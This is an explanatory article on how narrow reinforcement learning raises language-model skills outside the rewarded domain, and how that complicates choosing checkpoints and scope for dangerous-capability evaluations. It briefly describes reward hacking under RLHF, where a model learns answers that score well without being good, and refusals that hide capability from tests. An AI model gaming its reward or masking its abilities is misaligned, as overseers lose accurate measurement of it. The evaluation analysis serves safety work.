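# Unintended capability gains from narrow reinforcement learning, and how to scope dangerous-capability evaluations after it

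## What reinforcement learning adds to a language model, and when dangerous skills are tested

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use RL late in training, often on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as math problems and programming exercises. Training is called narrow RL when all the rewarded tasks come from one or a few domains. Narrow RL can also change other skills, and an improvement on tasks outside the rewarded domains is called a spillover gain. Some of the skills that might improve this way, such as breaking into computer systems, could cause harm, so developers test for them. If they ran those tests before the RL, the results may no longer describe the finished model.

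### From predicting text to working with tools

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge at this stage. The result is called a base model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training, and each later stage starts from the checkpoint the previous stage produced.

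The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published a complete sequence of this kind in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then continued the same prediction training on about 1.9 trillion carefully chosen tokens. This "mid-training" text included worked reasoning and transcripts of AI agents using tools, so the model had seen a good deal of agent behaviour before the team began rewarding it for acting as an agent.

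Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, usually comes next. It can make a model much more capable even before RL. For *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the public base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base on nine million examples. Before any RL, their checkpoint scored 90.8% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 84.2% for the finished model that the original developer had built on the same base. Many of the examples contained reasoning generated by other models, so the fine-tuned model could learn by imitation what those models had learned in their own training.

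RL was first used to train language models as RL from human feedback (RLHF), according to the short history in *LoongSage* (2026). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its prediction becomes the score. This approach suits qualities that have no answer key, like tone or helpfulness, but it is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model can learn to give answers that score well without being good. Chang and colleagues put RLHF at the end of their pipeline to limit how long the model trains on a score that is so easy to game.

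RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on a check of the output instead of a predicted preference. A mathematics answer gets 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, and a program is rewarded for passing tests. In practice, the check is not always a fixed rule. For the reasoning tasks in *K2-Horizon*, rules scored code and logic puzzles, while another language model served as a fallback judge for mathematics and science.

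The newest stage applies RL to long tasks with tools. The model works in an environment such as a search engine, a database or a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) and takes many turns before receiving a score. During this training, the average episode for one of the K2 Team's models grew from about 13 turns to 19.

The order of post-training stages varies. *Rufus-Air* applies SFT, then RL for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages of agent training, and finally RLHF. The K2 Team trained five separate RL specialists from one checkpoint, merged their weights, and did SFT last. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes a general shift from simple instruction tuning to pipelines with many stages.

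Every stage of these pipelines updates the same weights, so, as Chang and colleagues point out, nothing protects what an earlier stage achieved. Some of their model's benchmark scores rose after the stage that targeted them, and others fell. On Multi-Challenge, a test of long conversations, the score rose from 55.8% after instruction-following RL to 65.8% in the finished model, although none of the four stages in between targeted that test. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, the score fell from 67.8% after the coding-agent stage to 65.6% in the finished model.

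### One update, worked through

Much current RLVR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to predict what score to expect. GRPO instead compares each answer with other answers to the same problem (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

An update begins with one problem and a group of sampled answers. A checker scores each answer, and the algorithm computes its advantage:

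advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model produces four answers and only the first is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73. Each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right answer and lowers it for those in the other three, in proportion to these advantages.

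If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have received only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four answers score the same, the standard deviation is zero and the group provides no training signal, so the K2 Team discards such groups. In this kind of RL, the model therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time.

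The formula also does not identify which step earned the reward. In the K2 Team's version, one score for the whole episode applies to every token the model wrote, excluding only text returned by tools. If a correct answer included a second check of the arithmetic, training makes checking more likely, along with everything else in that answer. Checking could be useful well outside mathematics, so this is one plausible route to a spillover gain.

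How much a reinforcement learning run can change a model depends partly on the constraints in its training objective. The standard objective, set out in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), clips the incentive for large changes in probability and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model. The K2 Team trained all its specialists without the drift penalty.

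### One attempt or many

Two measures describe the effect of such training. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with a chance p of success on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The model in the example got one answer in four right. If its true success rate p is 0.25, its pass@4 is 1 − 0.75^4, or about 68%. An RL run that raised its single-attempt score to 68% would look like a large gain, but a tester who had allowed four attempts before the run would already have seen that figure. The difference has some practical importance for hacking, where an attacker can often see immediately whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't.

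A benchmark averages over problems of varying difficulty, so the average of p cannot go straight into the formula. For example, the K2 Team's specialist model for office work started with a pass@1 of 73.3% on its training tasks. If every task had been equally hard, 32 attempts would have solved practically all of them, but measured pass@32 was 90.7%, with all 32 attempts failing on the other 9.3% of tasks. By the end of RL, pass@1 had reached 89.3% and pass@32 had reached 98.1%. The team concluded that RL had mostly made existing ability reliable, and had somewhat extended what the model could solve at all. Researchers still dispute how far RL creates skills, and 32 failed attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a task, since a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt fails all 32 about half the time.

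### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model *can* do something that would help cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from propensity, which is whether a model *tends* to do harm. The paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Training can change capability and propensity in opposite directions. For example, the same training run may make a model better at virology and more inclined to refuse virology questions.

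Refusals can therefore hide a capability from a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, reports a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge on which the model scored 63% as marked. Counting refusals and partial, safety-limited answers as correct raised the score to 90%. OpenAI's alarm level, the score that calls for fuller tests or added safeguards, was 80%. The adjusted score is a deliberate upper bound and surely too high, but without the adjustment the model would have been below the alarm level. Another remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with all requests.

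Even then, a score depends on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. OpenAI therefore calls its own results a lower bound.

Developers usually test for dangerous capabilities in a few domains. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers in this industry body, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test for deception. Shevlane and colleagues give a longer list that includes persuasion, political strategy and long-horizon planning.

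Within a domain, tests vary widely in the resources they need. Screening tests are automated sets of questions or tasks, and a developer can finish a round of them in days. In-depth tests rely on people. Specialists may spend long sessions probing the model for dangerous help, or a developer may run uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes full simulations of a threat as extremely resource-intensive and says they may not be feasible for every model.

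The two sorts of test can give quite different impressions of a model's abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 0.58 on an automated virology test where human experts averaged 0.22. Biology experts who worked with the model gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning its help saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. A model that outscores virologists on hard questions is evidently still some way from replacing one, and the automated test alone would not have shown this.

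### Which checkpoint, and when the difference matters

A pre-RL checkpoint is any checkpoint from before the RL run in question. It may be a base model, a model instruction-tuned with SFT, or the product of an earlier RL run. The *Rufus-Air* pipeline contains all three.

Base models are hard to test because a low score may mean only that the model did not follow the instructions or answer in a form the grader could read. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark might not be informative before fine-tuning. An instruction-tuned checkpoint is a fairer baseline for measuring the effect of RL. In *Rufus-Air*, the reasoning stage raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 68.2% to 73.5%, but lowered the AIME score from 90.8% to 88.0%. Anyone who compared only the base model with the finished one would have credited RL with mathematical skill that came from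 SFT. If the checkpoint has already been through RL, the comparison measures only the effect of the next run. For example, the coding stage started from the reasoning stage's output and raised the score on a programming benchmark from 68.6% to 75.9%.

The gap between a tested checkpoint and a finished model causes practical problems in three situations. The first is when a developer applies an old result to a new model. OpenAI's biological assessment of GPT-6 Astra drew partly on earlier laboratory uplift studies, and Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of capabilities. The usual justification is that the new model scores no higher on general benchmarks than one already judged safe. This is reasonable if the new model is weaker in every domain. It is less reliable after narrow RL, because two models can score the same on general tests while one is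 more capable in a domain that matters for risk, a possibility the Frontier Model Forum raises.

RL may also continue after the tests. The tested and released models usually differ only modestly, because developers commonly test checkpoints close to the end of training. The extreme case would be testing only the base model, before any RL. Anthropic evaluates several checkpoints during training and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. However, its expert testers generally worked with an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, which Anthropic considered representative. Outside biosecurity testers also examined pre-release checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra. Studies with human participants provide the strongest evidence about a model, but they are slow and have to start early, so they are the most likely to use an older version. Some developers are trying to use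 automated measurements to confirm that a model has changed little since a tested checkpoint, but in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum judged these techniques not yet reliable.

In the remaining situation, someone else trains the model further, and whether anyone must then test it again depends on the wording of the policy or law. The extreme case occurs in this situation. Chang and colleagues started from published base weights and ran their RL on 8 to 32 server nodes, which many organisations outside the leading laboratories could obtain. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, their model scored 42.7%, against 24.7% for the original developer's finished version of the same base. SFT and RL both contributed to this difference, which tests on the original developer's version would not have detected.

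## Listing what may have improved: reasoning, coding and planning

Developers cannot repeat every test after every RL run, so they need a list of the skills most likely to have changed. The most useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on one subject and test it on others before and after. Training on mathematics raised planning scores in one model and lowered them in another, and studies with similar designs reached opposite conclusions about how common spillover gains are. Much of this conflict seems to come from differences in the checkpoints where training started.

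### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a public base model with 14 billion weights. The training ran for 140 steps on about 47,000 mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. For comparison, they used SFT to train two more copies of the base model on correct solutions to the same problems, written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One copy learned from solutions with long reasoning, and the other from solutions without it.

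RL raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 60.4% to 87.8%. The table gives its scores on four tests outside mathematics. GPQA covers science, LiveCodeBench covers programming, and HeadQA uses exam questions for healthcare specialists. ACPBench has multiple-choice questions about planning, such as which actions are possible in a situation and what they would change.

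| Test | Base model | After RL | After SFT, long reasoning | After SFT, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |

The RL model improved on all four tests, while both SFT models improved on science and planning but got worse at programming and the healthcare exam. The paper's printed average for the RL model is 60.0, but the mean of the model's four scores is 51.0. The RL model's lead over the better SFT model is therefore 5.7 points, not the 14.7 implied by the printed average.

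To compare models with a single number, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index:

relative gain on a test = (score after − score before) / score before

Transferability Index = 100% × (mean relative gain on the other tests) / (mean relative gain on mathematics tests)

Any index above zero counts as positive transfer. The RL model's mean relative gain was 176% on the four mathematics tests and 148% on the other tests (35% on GPQA, 37% on LiveCodeBench, 7% on HeadQA and 511% on ACPBench). The index is therefore 148 / 176, or about 84%, though the paper reports 79.6%. Without ACPBench, the mean gain on the other tests drops to 26% and the index to about 15%.

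Most of the apparent transfer comes from one planning test, ACPBench. SFT produced gains just as large on it, so whatever raised the score was not specific to RL. For the SFT model with long reasoning, the index is about 86% with ACPBench and roughly zero without it.

The starting score of 10.7% is also suspicious, because guessing would normally do better on multiple-choice questions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the same base model at 54.3% on ACPBench. After their own mathematics training run, the model scored 66.1%, close to the 65.4% in the earlier study. The two base-model scores differ by more than 40 points, perhaps because the base model often answered in a form that one team's grader could not read. The real planning gain was probably nearer 12 points than 55. Using the newer scores for the same four tests, the index is about 20%,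 although one of the four mathematics tests in that calculation is different.

The index can also make a model that learned little mathematics appear to transfer extremely well, because it divides by the gain in mathematics. The SFT model without long reasoning has an index of 741.5%, even though it got worse at programming and its AIME 2024 score rose only from 13.0% to 16.0%. Changes in points on each test are a safer guide to what needs retesting.

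Huan and colleagues also compared a wider set of RL and SFT models. They trained one of the SFT models themselves, and the rest were public models from other developers. All six of the listed RL models had a positive index on other reasoning tests, but so did eight of the nine SFT models. The methods differed more clearly on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, where all nine SFT models got worse and five of the six RL models improved. The models' starting points may explain part of this difference. All six RL models started from base models, which had plenty of room to improve at following instructions. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which had more of that ability to lose.

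### Experiments that found losses

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared 18 public RL models with their starting checkpoints on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and knowledge-heavy fields such as law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere.

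Outside the training domains, the changes behind these averages ranged from a loss of 27.9 points to a gain of 24.3, and six of the 18 models gained. Three models lost more than 23 points each, and without them the average would have been a gain of about 1.3. Eight models lost accuracy in their own training domain, so their results are weak evidence of what successful RL does to other skills.

The label "outside the domain" also covers both closely related and distant subjects. Models trained only on code gained 15.4 points on mathematics, more than the 9.5 they gained on code, but models trained on mathematics, code or both lost an average of 0.27 points in the knowledge-heavy fields. Hu and colleagues concluded that gains carry over when two domains require similar patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and code both require exact, step-by-step work, while a legal question may depend on interpretation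 or on facts the model never learned.

In a controlled experiment, they then trained three copies of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. None of the copies improved significantly outside its own domain, and the one trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics but lost 1.81 outside it. But when they repeated the mathematics run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount both in mathematics (6.47 points) and outside it (1.41 points).

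Hu and colleagues treat the Llama result as more evidence of weak generalization, because the gap between the two gains was about five points for both models. That is fair for a study of generalization, but a model that has improved at a risky skill needs a new safety test even if it improved more at mathematics. The results may differ between the two starting models because the DeepSeek model had already learned by imitation from a model trained with RL, leaving less for further RL to add outside mathematics.

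The evidence on logic puzzles is even less consistent. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one of six domains. Mathematics, coding and science scores often improved after training on another domain. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (working out a program's input or output without running it) improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. The team suggests that pretraining data includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost any kind of reasoning can bring out what the models learned from it.

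They kept the checkpoint from each run with the best average across all the test tasks. This somewhat favoured transfer, which makes the weak transfer to logic puzzles more convincing. They also tested two 32-billion-weight models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics. These scored about 1% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match people with houses, jobs and so on. A model of the same size with such puzzles in its training data scored 45.2%.

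Mathematics training may make models worse at logic puzzles. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on mathematics. The models' coding and science scores hardly changed, but the larger models got worse at zebra puzzles as training went on, most clearly at 14 billion weights.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B-Base on mathematics raised its zebra-puzzle score from 0.27% to 21.46%. The instruction-tuned version of the same model started at 31.50% and slipped to 29.66% after the same training. The mathematics training therefore probably brought out an ability in the base model that instruction tuning had already brought out in the other version. The gain on Knights and Knaves, a puzzle test that involves working out who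 is lying, is more convincing because the instruction-tuned model itself rose from 10.1% to 25.0%.

Training on Knights and Knaves puzzles also helped with mathematics, raising the base model's MATH500 score from 56.4% to 68.4%. But the instruction-tuned version scored 69.0% before any of this training, so again the base model may mostly have been catching up.

Losses were also larger in the base model. Li and colleagues trained both versions on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, and then tested them on HumanEval, a short programming test. The base model's score fell from 70.1% to 23.8%, while the instruction-tuned model's fell only from 82.9% to 79.9%. After training on code, the base model's MATH500 score fell by 5.6 points, while the instruction-tuned model's rose by 3. Experiments on base models can therefore exaggerate both the gains and the losses to expect from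 RL on an instruction-tuned model.

### The same mathematics data in two different models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the starting model more directly. They trained both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' dataset. Each run lasted 200 steps, and at each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems.

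| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (coding) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
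| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, including ACPBench and ToolUse. The experiment cannot show why, because the models differ in both family and amount of prior training. Still, a list of spillover gains from one model may not apply to another, even when the training data is identical.

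Gemma's tool-use result also suggests that developers can't reliably judge spillover from the size of the intended gain. Its MATH500 score rose by only 2 points, but its ToolUse score rose by 9.3 points. A developer who saw only the mathematics result might easily have decided that the model had hardly changed.

Qwen may still have the tool-use skill despite its lower ToolUse score. In one example, the task was to request five facts about axolotls through a named tool. The base model made a single correct call. The trained model made the same call but then invented further interaction and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. If the skill were dangerous, an attacker could cut the output off after the first call, so it would be a mistake to treat this kind of fall in score as a reduction in capability.

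When Cheng, Huang and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training data, the trained model scored 72.1% on ACPBench, a planning benchmark, compared with 66.1% without them. It also did better on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, scoring 46.2% compared with 33.1%. Code made up less than a tenth of the mixture, so a developer who describes a run as "mostly mathematics" may be leaving out the data that matters for planning.

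### Planning problems that 1,024 attempts had missed

These scores measure how reliably a model succeeds, but RL might also change which problems it can solve at all. To study this, Cheng, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem in several tests. One was BoxNet, a set of 100 planning problems in which the model must write a sequence of moves that brings coloured boxes to their targets.

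| Model and test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34 | 51 |
| Qwen with added code, BoxNet | 3.8 | 11.2 | 34 | 67 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16 | 30 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |

Mathematics training more than doubled Qwen's chance of solving a BoxNet planning problem in one attempt. It also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, and adding coding problems to the training raised it to 67%. So a pass@1024 test on the starting checkpoint would have missed many planning problems that the trained model could solve with the same number of attempts.

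Gemma's results show how misleading pass@1 can be as a measure of planning ability. Its pass@1 fell after training, even though the number of problems it solved at least once rose from 16 to 30. The trained model was less reliable on the 16 problems that both versions could solve, giving 2,819 fewer correct answers, but it also gave 1,011 correct answers on 14 problems that the original had never solved.

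One of those 14 problems required Gemma to move a blue box to a neighbouring square before delivering it. The original model failed all 1,024 times, so its true success rate was below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. After RL on mathematics, it succeeded 749 times (73%). In one pair of answers the researchers compared, both plans were correctly formatted, but the original model's plan delivered only the red box, while the trained model's plan delivered all three. This is a chosen example, and most problems changed far less. Still, it shows that even a thousand failures before RL do not rule out a fairly reliable skill afterwards.

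The AIME results are much weaker evidence because chance could easily have produced them. The apparent loss of range on AIME 2024 and the apparent gain on AIME 2025 each depend on two problems out of 30, and three of those four problems had between one and three correct answers in 1,024 attempts.

Results on individual coding problems also changed in both directions. On CodeContests, Qwen originally solved one problem about summing differences in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code, it never solved that problem, because every program it wrote ran out of time. On a problem about switching on lamps, it went from no correct answers to 74. Its overall pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 238 to 228 out of 377.

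### Why a task gains or loses

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these mixed results by proposing that a model has a stock of general strategies and that RL changes how often it uses each one. On this account, performance on another task improves if the task needs a strategy the model now uses more often, and gets worse if it needs one the model now uses less often.

They found some direct evidence for this by comparing Qwen's solutions before and after the mathematics run. They used 240 questions in mathematics, science and coding, with 16 answers per question from each version. Another language model grouped the answers by strategy, treating exhaustive search and algebraic simplification, for example, as different approaches. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the original model used three approaches, while the trained model used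 one of them, based on binary search, in all 16 answers.

In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. RL may not have created these strategies, because a strategy that the original model rarely uses could easily be absent from 16 answers.

The researchers then built a mathematical model with two stages: the language model picks a strategy and then carries it out. Its chance of success on a problem is

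P(success) = sum over valid strategies of P(choosing the strategy) × P(correct answer using it)

A strategy is valid if it can lead to a correct answer. RL rewards correct answers, so on the training problems it makes valid strategies more common. The change carries over to a new problem to the extent that the language model represents the new problem and the training problems in similar ways. The theory expresses this similarity as a number called feature overlap. For each strategy z, the new probability is proportional to

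P(z before RL) × product over training problems of [P(z on that problem after RL) / P(z on that problem before RL)]^overlap

If training doubled a strategy's probability on one problem, that problem doubles the strategy's weight on the new task when the overlap is 1 and has no effect on it when the overlap is 0.

The researchers then consider what happens if training continues to its end point with a vanishingly small penalty for drifting from the original model. Only the strategies with the most support from the training problems survive. Their relative popularity stays as it was, so the chance of choosing a valid strategy on the new task becomes

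P(valid after RL) = P(favoured and valid before RL) / P(favoured before RL)

Suppose a model approaches a planning problem by tracking every step 10% of the time, splitting it into cases 20% of the time, and answering immediately 70% of the time. Only tracking every step works on this problem. If mathematics training eliminates immediate answers and leaves the other two strategies in the same proportion, the chance of choosing the valid strategy rises from 10% to 10/30, or 33%. But on another task that calls for an immediate answer, the chance of choosing the right strategy falls from 70% to zero. Both effects come only from a change in how often the model uses strategies it already had.

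The theory can also explain why, after RL, a model solves new problems when allowed many attempts. Suppose the only valid strategy has a probability of 0.05% and is one of the favoured strategies, which together have a probability of 1%. If the model always carries out the valid strategy correctly, its pass@1024 before RL is about 40%. RL raises the strategy's probability to 0.05 / 1, or 5%, so the model is almost certain to succeed within 1,024 attempts. A tester would see this as a new ability, although the model already had the strategy before RL.

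In this theory, SFT reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations, while RL reinforces any strategy that earns a reward. This may explain why SFT hurt performance more than RL did in the experiment. After SFT on solutions from a Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on ten. The demonstrations may have been closer to what Qwen already tended to do.

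The theory fits the results well, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody measured the feature overlap between the mathematics problems and BoxNet, so the theory could not have predicted that BoxNet scores would rise. The comparison of strategies did not include planning questions or Gemma. The calculation for new tasks also assumes that RL does not change how well the model carries out each strategy, but mathematics training might make a model better at keeping track of a long series of steps, which would help with planning whichever strategy it chose. An evaluator does not need to know why a model became more capable, because it needs new tests whatever the cause.

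### What predicts a spillover gain

The starting checkpoint is probably the most useful guide to what may have improved. A base model may have abilities that it rarely uses well, and RL can bring them out quickly. If the checkpoint has already had instruction tuning or earlier RL, some of those gains have already happened. Its scores on the particular skill also matter. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that the range of problems a model could solve generally grew most on tasks where it could solve few at the start, such as BoxNet, so a low score before RL is a poor reason to leave a test out afterwards.

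Similarity between the trained and untrained tasks also helps identify what may have improved, as long as it is similarity in the kind of work involved and not just the subject. Mathematics and coding often improve together. Planning belongs on the list after training on either, since it also involves following the consequences of each step, though Gemma's lower ACPBench score shows that a gain is far from certain. Gains on logic puzzles are harder to predict, and knowledge-heavy subjects seem less likely to benefit unless the model has already learned the facts.

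The difficulty of the training problems can change the result even when the subject stays the same. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on a full range of mathematics problems and another mainly on hard ones. The copy trained mainly on hard problems scored higher on AIME 2024 (21.7% vs. 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval (73.1% vs. 82.3%). A developer who makes the problems harder partway through a project should not assume that earlier findings about spillover still hold.

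Model size and the choice of RL algorithm are less useful than they might seem for predicting what improved. Model size did not have a consistent effect in the comparison by Hu and colleagues. Outside coding, the Absolute Zero Reasoner coding model with 7 billion weights lost 23.3 points, while the version with 14 billion gained 24.3. The choice of RL algorithm mattered much less. When the team replaced GRPO with a related method, DAPO, in the small DeepSeek model, the loss outside mathematics changed only from 1.81 points to 1.27.

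A small overall change in a model's output does not rule out a large capability gain either. Huan and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far training had moved the model's next-token predictions on MATH500. The divergence was 0.084 for the RL model and 0.372 for the SFT model without long reasoning, so RL had changed the predictions much less. Yet RL had raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points and SFT by only 16.8. A developer who skipped new tests because the predictions had barely changed could miss the larger improvement.

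All these experiments used public models with at most 72 billion weights, and most used models with 14 billion or fewer. They rewarded short problems with checkable answers, whereas the newest RL runs also reward long tasks that involve tools. A gain in one of these models is therefore a reason to list the skill, but the size of the gain is a poor estimate of what will happen in a much larger model.

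## Listing what may have improved: recall of facts

It may not be safe to leave factual recall off the list, because RL could improve it without teaching the model any new facts. A model learns nearly all its facts in pretraining, and an RL run on mathematics teaches it nothing about viruses or solvents. But a model can fail to produce a fact that is stored in its weights, and if RL makes stored facts easier to recall, the model will do better on a knowledge test. Several experiments have found this effect, though nearly all of them rewarded the model for recalling facts. The evidence that mathematics training does the same is much weaker, and some models got worse at factual questions after it.

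### Storing a fact and reaching it

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured storage and recall separately. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the name of the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To check whether it could reach the fact without that help, they asked four questions with no passage. In the Oasis example, two would ask for the club and two, in reverse, for the band. The model answered each question eight times, and the team applied these rules:

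score on a question = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

stored = score above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks

known = score above 0.5 on all four questions without the passage

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer immediately, but only 11–12% when they could reason first. The rules probably widen the gap between storage and recall, because one success is enough to count a fact as stored and one failure out of four is enough to count it as unknown.

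Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could immediately recall 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

It is odd that reasoning helps with recall, since a question about where a band first played leaves nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by switching reasoning on and off in the same models, so that the stored knowledge stayed the same. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy on a set of hard factual questions from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2%, apparently because a longer text gives the model more computation before it answers.

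Real reasoning did better still, because the model often recalled related facts that served as cues. With reasoning switched off, the model still got most of the benefit when the researchers gave it a list of those facts, leaving out any that revealed the answer. Cues can also mislead, and when the model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

This suggests how mathematics training could improve recall. RL on mathematics often teaches a model to reason at length, and if the model also does this before answering a factual question, it gets more computation and more cues. This is only a hypothesis about what RL does, because switching on reasoning in a finished model differs from training a model to reason.

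### Medical codes and pairs of public models

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compares eight pairs of public models. Each pair has an instruct model, tuned to follow instructions, and a reasoning model, trained to reason at length before it answers. In one of the tests, MedConceptsQA, models choose which of four descriptions fits a medical code. For example, code 57.95 in one classification stands for replacing a urinary catheter. The codes form a hierarchy, and reasoning models often worked down it from the chapter to the individual procedure, while instruct models often tried to recall the answer directly.

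The researchers then told both kinds of model to recall the code's place in the hierarchy before choosing an answer. The table shows percentage accuracy with a plain prompt and with this structured one.

| Model pair | Instruct, plain | Reasoning, plain | Instruct, structured | Reasoning, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9 | 48.2 | 46.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.8 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 42.1 |
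| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 39.8 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 54.2 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.1 | 77.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.6 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 77.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 59.5 | 83.4 | 75.0 | 83.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 69.9 | 90.5 | 87.5 | 91.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 led DeepSeek-V3 by 23.7 points with the plain prompt but by only 7.5 with the structured prompt, because V3 improved so much. Across all eight pairs, the reasoning models' average lead fell from 16.4 points to 2.1, and the instruct model came out ahead in three pairs. The instruct models therefore already had most of the knowledge that seemed to set the reasoning models apart, and a tester could have found it with a suitable prompt.

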